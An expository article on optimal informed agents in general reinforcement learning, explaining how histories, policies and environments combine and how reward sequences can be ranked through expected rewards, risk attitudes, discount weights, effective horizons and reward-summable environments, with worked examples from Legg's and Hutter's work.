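# Optimal informed agents and the choice of a preference over reward sequences

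## Agents, environments and the reward sequences they produce

An optimal informed agent knows the probability law of its environment and makes the best choices that this knowledge permits. The concept comes from general reinforcement learning, which studies agents that act for reward in environments that may depend on the whole past, without assuming that situations repeat or that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Researchers use the optimal informed agent mainly as an upper limit on performance, since no agent can expect to do better in an environment than one that already knows the environment's law. Each way of behaving yields its own reward sequence, which may be endless, so "optimal" has no meaning until someone specifies which sequences are preferable. Economists face the same problem when they compare infinite streams of payoffs.

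### The cycle of action and reward

In the basic model, an agent and an environment exchange signals in numbered cycles. In each cycle the agent sends an action, and the environment returns a perception made up of an observation and a reward. The observation gives the agent ordinary information, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) takes the actions from a finite set of symbols and lets every reward be a rational number between 0 and 1. One of his example sets of perceptions has three members: "cold" with reward 0.0, "warm" with reward 1.0 and "hot" with reward 0.3.

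Control engineers use the same model but call the agent a controller and the environment a plant. The model is general enough to cover both landing an aeroplane and writing a prize-winning novel. Rewards come from outside the agent, so it can influence them only through its actions, and the effects can be delayed. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes a series of chess games with one move per cycle, where the agent receives a reward of 1 only at the end of a game it has won. An agent that considered only its next reward would play very bad chess. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, notes that every action is available to the agent in every cycle, so whoever specifies a chess environment must also specify what happens after an illegal move.

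### Histories, policies and environments

The record of all actions, observations and rewards so far is the history. After two cycles it reads a₁o₁r₁a₂o₂r₂, or a₁x₁a₂x₂ if x stands for an observation together with its reward. Two rules extend the history from one cycle to the next:

- A policy, π, gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history h. Its probabilities have the form π(a | h).
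- An environment, μ, gives the probability of each next perception, given the history and the latest action. Its probabilities have the form μ(x | h, a).

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still uses essentially these definitions of agent and environment. The definitions don't specify how either one works internally. Legg allows the agent's probabilities to come from a computer program, from the successive digits of the square root of *e*, or from a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

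The vertical bar in μ(x | h, a) can mislead because, as Aslanides points out, actions are inputs to the environment and μ assigns them no probabilities. It specifies only what would follow each action. Perceptions up to a given cycle must also not depend on actions the agent takes later.

It follows that neither π nor μ alone gives the probability of a history. Together they do, by multiplication of their conditional probabilities in the order in which the events occur:

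P(a₁x₁a₂x₂) = π(a₁) · μ(x₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁x₁) · μ(x₂ | a₁x₁a₂)

Each further cycle adds one factor from the policy and one from the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this combination as an operation that takes a policy and an environment and yields a single distribution over histories.

Removing the actions and observations from a history leaves the reward sequence r₁, r₂, r₃, and so on. In a fixed environment, each policy therefore determines a probability distribution over infinite reward sequences, so choosing a policy means choosing one of these distributions. If the policy and environment are both deterministic, the distribution assigns probability 1 to a single sequence.

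### The two-coins game

Legg illustrates the model with a guessing game. In each cycle someone tosses two fair 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will show before the coins settle. If the guess is right, the agent keeps both coins, a reward of 1 dollar; otherwise the reward is 0. The observation is the number of heads. Two of the four equally likely outcomes show exactly one head, so a guess of one is right with probability 1/2, while guesses of zero and two are each right with probability 1/4.

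| Guess | Probability of reward 1 | Probability of reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 head | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 heads | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The environment μ consists of these odds, the same in every cycle and after every history. The policy "always guess one" puts probability 1 on that guess each time. Under this policy, the history in which the first toss shows one head and the second shows none has probability 1 · 1/2 · 1 · 1/4 = 1/8. A second toss with two heads is just as likely and also loses, so the reward sequence begins 1, 0 with probability 1/4. Under the policy "always guess zero", it begins that way with probability 1/4 · 3/4 = 3/16. A policy may also randomize. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between guessing zero and guessing one wins with probability 3/8, halfway between the two guesses' probabilities of winning.

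A strong enough bias in the coins changes the best guess. If each coin lands heads with probability p, the chances of zero, one and two heads are (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p². Guessing two is best when p is above 2/3, and guessing zero is best when p is below 1/3.

The game is easy because the agent's guesses don't affect the coins, so a good guess now never reduces later rewards. With fair coins, "one" is the best guess in every cycle, however much weight we give early rewards relative to late ones. In most environments, the agent's actions do affect what happens later.

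### No states, and perhaps no way back

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, an environment in which the next perception depends only on the last observation and the current action. One of Legg's examples is a ring-shaped board with 20 cells. A die roll determines how far a pebble moves, the agent chooses the direction, and the reward is 1 whenever the pebble lands on cell 5 or cell 15. An agent that sees the pebble's current cell does not need to remember how the pebble got there. A summary of the history that is sufficient for predicting everything that follows is called a state.

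General reinforcement learning does not require a notion of state. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter refers only to observations and lets policy and environment depend on the complete history. A variant of the two-coins game shows why the latest observation may not be enough to predict the next. Before the first cycle, a fair random draw selects either a pair of fair coins or a pair of two-headed coins, and the chosen pair is used in every cycle. The chance of two heads in the first cycle is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/4 = 5/8. If two heads appear, the chance of the same result in the next cycle rises to 17/20. If a tail ever appears, the coins must be fair, and the chance is 1/4 in every later cycle. The prediction after two heads therefore depends on whether a tail appeared in any earlier cycle, perhaps hundreds of cycles ago.

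One can recover the Markov form by including history in the state. Legg proves that an environment that depends on the last n observations and actions is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger set of observations, each of which encodes a stretch of recent history. With no limit on n, the state has to be the whole history. Hutter defines the state this way and notes that every state then occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime. Aslanides instead gives the environment a hidden state, which in the variant game would include which pair of coins is in play. That restores the Markov property for the environment, but it is of limited help to an agent that cannot observe the state.

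General reinforcement learning also does not assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Theorems about learning in Markov decision processes often require the process to be ergodic, which in practice means that the agent can always recover from a bad situation. Legg retells an example of Hutter's in which the agent's first action opens one of two unmarked doors. Behind one door rewards are plentiful for ever, behind the other there are none, and the agent cannot return once it has gone through. This environment is itself a Markov decision process, so the trap comes from the lack of ergodicity and not from dropping states.

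### What the informed agent knows

An informed agent knows which door leads to the rewards because μ specifies it. Hutter calls this agent AIμ. It knows μ and acts optimally for it. Legg remarks that such an agent in a sense knows its environment before interacting with it, since its designer used μ to construct the agent. Hutter gives blackjack as an example of a known environment and driving a car in the real world as an example of an unknown one. An agent that has to learn, such as Hutter's AIXI, must use its history to find out what sort of environment it is in. In the two-coins game, a learner might count heads and change its guess if the coins began to look biased, while the informed agent doesn't need to count because μ includes any bias.

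The informed agent knows μ, and therefore the odds, but it is as exposed to luck as any other agent. In the game with fair coins, it always guesses "one" and loses half the time on average. With probability 1/1024, it loses its first ten guesses in a row. It has made no error when this happens, and no other policy offered better odds.

An informed agent cannot simply write down its actions in advance because, as Hutter explains, a policy and a probabilistic environment together do not determine the history, and each new perception brings information that the agent lacked at the start. In the variant with the lot, the informed agent knows that the lot was fair but does not know how it fell. It guesses "two" until the first tail appears and "one" from then on. This is learning in a loose sense, but the agent's knowledge of μ does not change, since the probabilities in μ were correct for every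 possible history from the beginning.

Hutter allows the probabilities in μ to arise either because the environment behaves randomly or because it is deterministic and the agent has only probabilistic information about which deterministic environment it is in. The two can also be mixed, and the lot followed by tosses of fair coins could be read as such a mixture. The calculations are the same in every case. The probability that given actions lead to a certain string of perceptions equals the total probability of all the deterministic environments that would respond to those actions with that string, so the theory does not require objective chance to exist.

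Some of the literature does not require probabilities to sum to one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines both policies and environments with semimeasures, under which the probabilities of all the ways to continue a string may sum to less than the probability of the string itself. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites one interpretation in which the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies and the interaction stops.

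### Where the idea comes from

The problem of acting well under known probabilities is much older than AIμ. It belongs to sequential decision theory, which Hutter traces to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s and, before that, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Hutter recast the theory in terms of complete histories in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and developed it in a 2003 report and a 2005 book. He says the chapter on AIμ contains nothing remarkable and only presents the essence of sequential decision theory in a new form, with the notation he needed later for unknown environments.

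Hutter's AIμ maximizes the expected sum of rewards over a lifetime of m cycles, where m is large but finite. He keeps m finite because the limit might not exist if m grows without bound. Legg, whose thesis Hutter supervised, treats the same agent in a section titled "Optimal informed agents", but lets its life continue forever. He opens the section by acknowledging that telling an agent to get as much reward as possible is not precise enough, because an environment may permit many reward sequences and it is unclear which is preferable.

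## Why "as much reward as possible" does not say which agent is best

Legg introduces the problem with two agents. The first immediately finds a way to earn a reward of 0.5 and earns it in every cycle. The second spends its first 90 cycles looking for the best possible source of reward and averages 0.1 per cycle while it looks. It then finds that source and receives 1, the highest possible reward, in every later cycle.

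### The totals change places

After n cycles, the first agent has a total reward of 0.5n. Once its search is over, the second agent has 9 from the first 90 cycles and 1 for each cycle since, so its total is 9 + (n − 90) = n − 81.

| Cycles completed | Total of the first agent | Total of the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 | 19 |
| 162 | 81 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 919 |

The totals are equal when 0.5n = n − 81, which gives n = 162. The first agent has collected more reward if both stop before cycle 162, and the second has if they stop later.

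If the two agents never stop, both totals are infinite. Ranked by total reward, they are then equal, and an agent that earned 0.001 in every cycle would be equal to them too. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, note that an endless running total can settle at a finite value, grow without limit, or oscillate. Rewards between 0 and 1 rule out oscillation, since the total can never fall. With negative rewards, the total can oscillate. For example, if rewards of 1 and −1 alternate, it switches between 1 and 0 forever. Researchers who use plain totals for endless processes therefore mostly study cases where the total settles, such as a process that eventually reaches a state with no further rewards.

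A finite life removes the infinities but does not settle which agent is better. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a plain sum also assumes a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives. Someone who plans to run an agent for 1,000 cycles may still prefer Legg's first agent because they need results early. Legg says that we sometimes want good performance quickly, and at other times may care only that the agent eventually performs as well as possible.

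The two difficulties correspond to the two roles of discounting in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Discounting keeps the sum finite and expresses a preference about time. The paper instead admits only environments whose total reward is finite, so a plain sum is enough. The preference about time is then built into the rewards, so whoever designed them has already made the choice.

Knowing the environment does not help with this choice. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives a fully specified environment in which a different action is best under each of three common measures, all reasonable readings of "as much reward as possible". The agent chooses once, at the start. The first action soon leads to a small steady reward, the second to a much larger one after a longer delay, and the third to a slightly larger one still, 11 per step, after a slightly longer delay.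 (Rewards in this example can exceed 1.) Over the first five steps the actions yield totals of 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. If a reward loses a tenth of its worth with each step of delay, the actions score 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third has the highest long-run average reward.

### One expected reward for each cycle

Legg's two agents can be compared as if each had a fixed reward sequence, but most policies produce different sequences depending on chance. Lattimore and Hutter deal with chance by averaging over it separately in each cycle. The expected reward of a policy in cycle k is

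R_k = Σ P(h) · r_k(h)

where the sum runs over all histories h of length k, P(h) is the probability that the policy and the environment together give to h, and r_k(h) is the reward in the last cycle of h. The numbers R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on make up the policy's expected reward sequence.

In the two-coins game with fair coins, the policy "always guess one" has the expected reward sequence 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, and so on. In the variant where a lot first decides between fair and two-headed coins, the informed agent, which guesses "two" until a tail appears and "one" afterwards, wins the first cycle with probability 5/8. In the second cycle it is certain to win if the coins are two-headed. If they are fair, it has seen a tail with probability 3/4 and now wins half the time, and otherwise it guesses "two" again and wins a quarter of the time. Its expected reward in the second cycle is therefore

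1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · (3/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4) = 23/32.

Later terms rise towards 3/4. The agent never actually receives 23/32, because every reward in this game is either 0 or 1.

Maximizing expected reward thus means finding the maximum of a list, but lists, unlike single numbers, have no built-in order of size. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* raises the same question: "what precise aspect of this sequence do we wish to maximize?" It answers that, in general, we maximize the expected value of "some specific function of the reward sequence", but we still have to choose the function.

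One policy dominates another if its expected reward is at least as high in every cycle and higher in at least one. Anyone who prefers more expected reward to less in each cycle will accept this ranking, and no set of non-negative weights on the cycles can reverse it.

Dominance is sometimes enough to identify a best policy. In the game with the lot, "always guess two" has an expected reward of 5/8 in every cycle. The informed agent's policy has the same expected reward in the first cycle and a higher one in every later cycle. No other policy has a higher expected reward than the informed agent's in any cycle, because guesses don't affect the coins.

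Dominance does not rank Legg's two agents. The second agent's rewards average 0.1 during the search, so they must fall below the first agent's 0.5 in at least one cycle, and the second cannot dominate the first. The first cannot dominate the second either, because the second receives 1 in every cycle after the search.

Legg's second agent has to search because it does not know its environment. If a reward of 1 was available from the beginning, an informed agent would take it at once, and its sequence of 1 in every cycle would dominate both of the other sequences. The example is a problem for an informed agent only if the environment forces it to go through a period of low reward first. For instance, the agent might need 90 cycles to build a machine that then yields 1 per cycle. An informed agent would know how long the machine takes to build and what it yields, but would still need to be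 told whether the later rewards are worth the wait.

### Combining rewards over chance

Using the expected reward sequence already involves a decision about preferences, because it averages over chance before we compare rewards at different times. Suppose an agent's first action determines all its rewards. One action brings 0.5 in every cycle for certain. The other tosses a fair coin once and brings 1 in every cycle for heads or 0 in every cycle for tails. The expected reward from the toss is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 0.5 in every cycle, so the two actions have the same expected reward sequence.

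Lattimore and Hutter define a policy's value as a weighted sum of the terms in its expected reward sequence. Two policies with the same sequence therefore get the same value whatever the weights, so no choice of how much early and late rewards count can rank the certain 0.5 above or below the toss. A designer may still care a great deal which one the agent chooses, because with the toss there is an even chance that the agent never earns anything.

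This difficulty resembles the one with Legg's agents, except that the trade-off is between outcomes rather than cycles. The toss gives more than the certain reward if the coin lands heads and less if it lands tails, just as Legg's second agent gets less reward early and more late. In both cases someone has to decide how much a gain in one outcome or cycle makes up for a loss in another.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, mention expected accumulated reward as one possible measure of an agent's quality. Another is the largest accumulated reward that the agent is guaranteed to reach with a given probability. The table applies this second measure to the two actions over 100 cycles, and to a third action for which a new fair coin determines the reward in each cycle. The third action has the same odds as guessing "one" in the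 two-coins game.

| Action | Expected reward in each cycle | Total after 100 cycles | Total guaranteed with probability 0.9 | Total guaranteed with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One toss for all cycles | 0.5 | 0 or 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A new toss in each cycle | 0.5 | 40 to 60 in about 96% of cases | 44 | 51 |

With a required probability of 0.9, the certain reward is best and the single toss is worst, but the two swap places at 0.4. A designer who uses this measure must therefore choose the probability. The designer must also choose the period over which rewards accumulate, and so still has to decide how to combine rewards over time.

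Expected utility is a more common way to express an attitude to risk. A utility function assigns a number to each amount of reward, and the agent maximizes the expected value of that number. Puterman and Chan compare a certain 100 dollars with a coin toss for 200 dollars or nothing. A risk-neutral person, who looks only at expected reward, is indifferent between the two. A person prefers the certain amount if their utility is the square root of the reward, and the toss if it is the square. With the square root, for a single cycle of the example above, the certain 0.5 has a utility of about 0.71 and the toss has an expected utility of 0.5.

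Adding up the utility of each cycle's reward gives the single toss and the repeated tosses the same expected utility, because in any one cycle both offer an even chance of 1 or 0. But over 100 cycles the repeated tosses almost always bring a total near 50, while the single toss brings either 100 or 0. To tell them apart, the utility function has to apply to the whole reward sequence. For example, if utility is the square root of the average reward over the 100 cycles, the expected utility is about 0.707 for the certain reward, about 0.706 for the repeated tosses and 0.5 for the single toss.

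Puterman and Chan's general formula for expected utility does allow utilities of whole sequences. Someone might want these because their attitude to the next risk depends on what has already happened. In one of Puterman and Chan's examples, a football coach whose team is behind near the end of a game may take risks that they would avoid if the team were ahead.

It therefore matters whether we combine over chance or over time first. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, discuss an economic model of preferences with independent components for risk within a single period and for time. The risk component replaces the uncertain consumption in each period with an equally good certain amount, and the time component ranks the resulting sequences. With square-root utility, an even chance of 1 or 0 is worth a certain 0.25, so at the outset both kinds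 of toss become 0.25 in every cycle and count as equally good. If we instead summarize each possible reward sequence in one number first and then apply an attitude to risk to those numbers, as in the calculation with the average over 100 cycles, one kind of toss can count as better than the other.

Puterman and Chan note that most work on Markov decision processes, including their own book, assumes risk neutrality and uses rewards directly. This is reasonable if the designer has set the rewards so that a certain 0.5 is as good as an even chance of 1 or 0, which is how utilities work under the standard axioms for expected utility. If the rewards are amounts of money or numbers of games won, the designer may not be indifferent between the two.

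### What a complete answer must supply

Puterman and Chan distinguish a Markov decision process, which specifies how actions lead to rewards, from a Markov decision problem, which adds a criterion for comparing policies. An informed agent in a general environment also needs a criterion, and its designer must start by ordering reward sequences. The ordering must determine, for instance, whether a reward of 0.5 for ever is better than 90 lean cycles followed by 1 for ever. It doesn't need to rank every pair of sequences, as the game with the lot shows, but it must rank enough of them that some policy is at least as good as every other.

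The designer must then also rank probability distributions over reward sequences, since a policy usually determines only such a distribution. The ordering of the sequences does not determine this ranking. Two designers can agree that 1 for ever is better than 0.5 for ever, and that 0.5 for ever is better than 0 for ever, and still disagree about whether to choose 0.5 for ever over a coin toss between the other two.

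Finally, the extended ordering must have a best policy, and some orderings have none. Suppose an agent can press a button once. It earns nothing before the press, and if it presses in cycle n, it earns 1 − 1/n in every later cycle. A designer who cares only about the level of reward the agent eventually reaches will prefer a later press to any earlier one, but an agent that always waits for a later cycle never presses and earns nothing. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a best policy always exists in their setting if the agent maximizes a weighted sum of expected rewards and the weights have a finite sum.

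## Ranking reward sequences by discount weights

The standard way to rank reward sequences is to multiply the reward in each cycle by a weight and compare the sums. Lattimore and Hutter trace this method to a model that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. They note that economists and computer scientists still use it widely, despite criticism.

### A finite number for every sequence

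The designer chooses a discount sequence, γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, with no negative weights and a finite sum. Of two reward sequences, the better is the one with the larger weighted sum

γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

This sum is always finite. The running total never falls, because no term is negative, and it never exceeds the sum of the weights, because no reward exceeds 1, so it must converge. Legg uses this argument to show that an agent's expected weighted reward exists in every environment.

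We write Γₖ for the remaining weight at cycle k, γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂ + …, so Γ₁ is the sum of all the weights. Dividing the weighted sum by Γ₁ gives the value of the sequence, a weighted average of its rewards that lies between 0 and 1. The division doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes the numbers easier to read. Whatever the weights, a reward of 0.5 in every cycle has value 0.5 and a reward of 0.001 in every cycle has value 0.001, so these two sequences no longer tie as they did when both totals were infinite. If the rewards depend on chance, we use the expected reward in each cycle instead.

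### One rule for Legg's two agents

Legg's first agent earns 0.5 in every cycle, so its weighted sum is 0.5Γ₁. His second agent earns 0.1 per cycle for 90 cycles and 1 per cycle after that. The first 90 cycles carry a weight of Γ₁ − Γ₉₁, so the second agent's weighted sum is

0.1(Γ₁ − Γ₉₁) + Γ₉₁ = 0.1Γ₁ + 0.9Γ₉₁.

This is more than 0.5Γ₁ exactly when

Γ₉₁/Γ₁ > 4/9.

The ratio on the left is the share of the total weight that falls after the search. The second agent earns 0.4 less per cycle than the first during the search and 0.5 more per cycle afterwards. The two agents earn the same weighted total when the weights of the early and late cycles are in the ratio 5 to 4, so the late cycles carry 4/9 of the total weight.

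The most common choice is geometric weights, γₖ = αᵏ for some rate α between 0 and 1, so each cycle of delay multiplies a reward's weight by α. The remaining weight is Γₖ = αᵏ/(1 − α), and the ratio Γ₉₁/Γ₁ is α⁹⁰. The second agent therefore ranks higher when α is above the 90th root of 4/9, which Legg gives as about 0.991.

A fixed lifetime of m cycles also fits the scheme, with weight 1 on each cycle up to m and 0 on every later one. If the lifetime is longer than the search, the ratio is (m − 90)/m. This exceeds 4/9 when m > 162, where 162 is the cycle at which the two undiscounted totals are equal.

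Quadratic weights have γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)). This equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so neighbouring terms cancel when we add the weights from cycle k onward, leaving Γₖ = 1/k. The ratio is only 1/91, so the quick earner wins easily.

| Weights | Γ₉₁/Γ₁ | Value of first agent | Value of second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, rate 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.109 |
| Geometric, rate 0.99 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.464 |
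| Geometric, rate 0.992 | 0.485 | 0.5 | 0.537 |
| Lifetime of 100 cycles | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| Lifetime of 1,000 cycles | 0.910 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| Quadratic | 0.011 | 0.5 | 0.110 |

The rule assumes a reward of 0.1 in each cycle of the search, as Legg's calculation does, and it can fail if 0.1 is only the average. If the second agent earned 1 in each of its first nine cycles and nothing in the next 81, its average over the search would still be 0.1. But quadratic weights put 9/10 of the total weight on the first nine cycles, so its value would be 9/10 + 1/91, or about 0.91, and it would beat the first agent.

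### How far ahead an agent looks

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) compares several kinds of weights by their effective horizon. The effective horizon at cycle k is the smallest number of cycles h for which Γₖ₊ₕ ≤ Γₖ/2, which means that at least half of the weight remaining at cycle k falls within the next h cycles.

| Weights | γₖ | Remaining weight Γₖ | Effective horizon at cycle k |
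|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime m | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 |
| Geometric | αᵏ | αᵏ/(1 − α) | ln 2 / ln(1/α) |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/k | k |
| Power, with ε > 0 | 1/k^(1+ε) | about 1/(ε·k^ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)·k |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k·(ln k)²) | about 1/ln k | about k² |

The approximate entries become accurate as k grows. Horizons are rounded up to whole cycles. The near-harmonic formula is undefined at k = 1 because ln k is zero, so the designer has to set the first weight separately.

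The formula gives 13.5 for a geometric rate of 0.95, so the effective horizon is 14 cycles. For a rate of 0.991 it gives 76.7, so the horizon is 77 cycles. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter instead use "effective horizon" for 1/(1 − α), which is 20 cycles at a rate of 0.95 and about 111 at 0.991. Hutter's 2006 paper calls this second measure the quasi-horizon and defines it for all weights as Γₖ/γₖ.

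Neither measure marks a point beyond which rewards stop counting. At a rate of 0.991, about 44% of the weight still lies more than 90 cycles ahead, which is why Legg's second agent comes so close to winning even though its search lasts longer than the effective horizon. Distant rewards lose influence quickly at lower rates. Legg and Hutter calculate that at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is 10 cycles away and just over 0.004 if it is 100 cycles away.

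The geometric horizon is the same at every age, while the quadratic horizon equals the agent's age in cycles. The difference shows when an agent does not choose between Legg's two sequences until cycle k. From then on, it can receive either 0.5 per cycle or 0.1 per cycle for 90 cycles followed by 1 per cycle forever. The rule is the same as before, except that the ratio is now Γₖ₊₉₀/Γₖ.

With geometric weights this ratio is α⁹⁰ whatever k is, so an agent that rejects the search in its first cycle rejects it at every age. With quadratic weights the ratio is k/(k + 90), which exceeds 4/9 once k is greater than 72, so the agent rejects the search while it is young and accepts it from cycle 73 onward. This switch is consistent with the agent's original preferences, because its weights implied from the start that it should accept such an offer in cycle 73. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 1,000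 cycles does the opposite. It accepts the search up to cycle 838 and rejects it after cycle 839, when too few cycles remain for the search to be worthwhile.

Hutter objects to constant horizons because, for every horizon, some task requires a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Lengthening the search in Legg's example creates such a task for any geometric rate. Even at a rate of 0.999, an agent rejects a search of 811 cycles or more. An agent with quadratic weights accepts any search shorter than 1.25 times its age, so it eventually becomes willing to accept a search of any given length. Hutter finds this appealing because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance, and he suggests that people aged k years also seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

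However, this advantage comes late. In its first cycle, an agent with quadratic weights has a horizon of one cycle, so its later farsightedness doesn't help if the important choice comes at the start. The designer can correct this by using power weights with a small ε, which spread the weight over many more cycles. Legg's second agent ranks higher at the outset if ε is below about 0.16.

### The reasons for discounting

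Every summable sequence of discount weights keeps sums finite, so finiteness is no basis for choosing between them. Geometric rates of 0.99 and 0.992 both give finite sums, but they rank Legg's two agents in opposite orders.

A second reason to use geometric weights is convenience. Legg counts their simple mathematics as a major advantage and uses them for the learning algorithms later in his thesis, but he leaves the weights unspecified when he defines the optimal agent. Lattimore and Hutter also point out that geometric weights are summable and keep an agent's plans stable as time passes. Convenience is a good reason to study geometric weights first, but it doesn't justify giving less weight to results 1,000 cycles from now if the designer cares about them.

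Lattimore and Hutter mention two further justifications that appeal to facts about the world. One is that geometric weights model a fixed rate of interest. If money earns 5% per cycle, a dollar in the next cycle is worth 1/1.05, or about 0.952, dollars now. The threshold for Legg's agents corresponds to interest of about 0.9% per cycle. This reasoning suits the two-coins game, where the rewards are dollars that their owner can bank, but not rewards that stand for chess games won, since nobody can invest a win in cycle 10 to have more wins in cycle 20.

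The other justification is the chance of death. An agent that survives each cycle with probability α reaches cycle k with probability αᵏ⁻¹. If it does not care what happens after its death, its expected undiscounted total is r₁ + αr₂ + α²r₃ + …, which ranks sequences exactly as geometric weights do. On this reading, Legg's second agent is better when the chance of death is below about 0.9% per cycle.

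The argument supports geometric weights only if the danger is constant, because other weights imply a danger that changes over time. Quadratic weights would be right for an agent whose chance of dying between cycle k and the next is 2/(k + 2), which is 2/3 after the first cycle and about 2% after the 90th. A designer who finds this pattern implausible needs another reason to use quadratic weights.

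A more basic problem for an informed agent is that the chance of the interaction stopping is a fact about the environment, so it belongs in μ, and discounting for it as well counts it twice. Suppose this chance is 0.5% per cycle. If μ includes it and the designer does not discount, the share of survival-weighted reward opportunities after the search is 0.995⁹⁰, or about 0.64, and the second agent ranks higher. If the designer also applies geometric weights with a rate of 0.995 to allow for the same danger, the share falls to about 0.41, and the first agent ranks higher. Discount weights are also the same for every policy, so they cannot represent a danger that depends on what the agent does.

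### How much the choice of weights decides

If one policy dominates another, no choice of discount weights can reverse their order. But if each of two sequences has the higher reward in at least one cycle, a designer can make either one rank higher by putting nearly all the weight on a cycle where its reward is higher.

This leads to the objection that discounting does not answer the question of which sequence is better. Legg and Hutter write in *Universal Intelligence* that geometric discounting merely expresses the balance between near and distant rewards as a parameter. Hutter makes a similar complaint in his 2006 paper. Geometric weights seem to avoid the arbitrary choice of a lifetime or horizon, but their effective horizon is also an arbitrary choice, and the theory provides no way to fix the rate in advance.

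The objection also applies to quadratic weights, even though they have no adjustable rate, because they depend on where the count of cycles begins. If the designer treats the agent's first cycle as cycle 73, Legg's second agent ranks higher from the start under the same formula. Using the exponent 2 rather than some other power is also a choice.

How strong the objection is depends on what the weights are for. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of machine intelligence, and a free parameter would have given them a family of definitions. The designer of an informed agent for one environment instead needs to state a preference that the agent can act on, and a parameter is useful for that. Two designers who disagree about Legg's agents can find out that one has a rate of 0.99 in mind and the other 0.992, and then argue about that difference. But neither can cite the formula as evidence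 that their rate is right.

### Building the time preference into the environment

To remove the parameter, Legg and Hutter use the plain sum of rewards and admit only environments in which that sum can never exceed 1. Legg calls these environments reward-summable. Neither of his two agents, as described, could exist in such an environment, because the first agent's total reward would exceed 1 in its third cycle.

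Any discount sequence can still be moved into the environment. The designer scales the weights to sum to 1 and makes the environment give a reward of γₖrₖ in cycle k instead of rₖ. With quadratic weights, Legg's first agent would receive 1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, for a total of 0.5, while the second agent's total would be about 0.110. These totals match the discounted values in the earlier table. Legg builds one of his own examples this way. The agent receives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ in cycle k if its action differs from its previous one, which keeps the total within the limit.

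The new scheme can also express preferences that no list of weights can. Lattimore and Hutter observe that the environment can capture both a preference for early or late rewards and the risk of delay. For example, a crop may lose half its worth with each cycle it stays in the field but keep its full worth once the agent has stored it in a barn. The loss from a delay then depends on the agent's earlier actions, which a discount weight cannot reflect because it depends only on the cycle number.

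The designer gives up some control by doing without explicit weights. Lattimore and Hutter point out that such weights let whoever controls the agent adjust its shortsightedness directly. For example, raising α from 0.99 to 0.992 makes an agent more patient without changing μ. Without weights, the designer has to rewrite the rewards throughout the environment, which for an informed agent means supplying a different μ. Legg acknowledges the extra condition on environments as the drawback of this approach.

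Some critics told Legg and Hutter that limiting the total reward is unrealistic, because an artificial game can easily have such a limit but there seems to be no reason why the universe should have one. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe itself contains no rewards for particular agents. A separate goal system interprets the state of the world and issues the rewards, and the limit applies to that system, which they treat as part of the environment for simplicity. They add that geometric or harmonic discounting would be a simple way to enforce the limit.

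The reply answers the charge of unrealism, but it also shows that whoever builds the goal system may still have to choose weights. Legg and Hutter can avoid that choice because their measure of intelligence averages an agent's performance over all computable reward-summable environments, which Legg says in effect represents every possible time preference. An informed agent, by contrast, has only one environment and therefore only one time preference.

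Later work has kept the idea with different conditions. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also leaves discounting to the environments and defines value only for those in which every agent's value exists. For weights that are not summable, Lattimore and Hutter require that the expected weighted reward still to come shrinks towards zero over time under every policy, but they set no fixed limit on the total. A constant reward of 0.5 with no discounting fails this test too, because the reward still to come is always infinite.

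### Rescaling and shifting the rewards

The numbers that represent rewards are partly a matter of convention, and some changes to them leave the ranking the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant multiplies every weighted sum by that constant, which preserves their order. If every sequence is infinite, adding a constant b to every reward adds bΓ₁ to every weighted sum, which also preserves their order.

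Hutter uses both operations to convert rewards between any two bounds a and b into rewards between 0 and 1, by replacing r with (r − a)/(b − a). The usual restriction to this range therefore loses no generality for endless sequences with summable weights. Subtracting 1 from all the rewards of Legg's two agents gives the first −0.5 in every cycle, and the second −0.9 during the search and 0 afterwards. The second still ranks higher exactly when Γ₉₁/Γ₁ exceeds 4/9.

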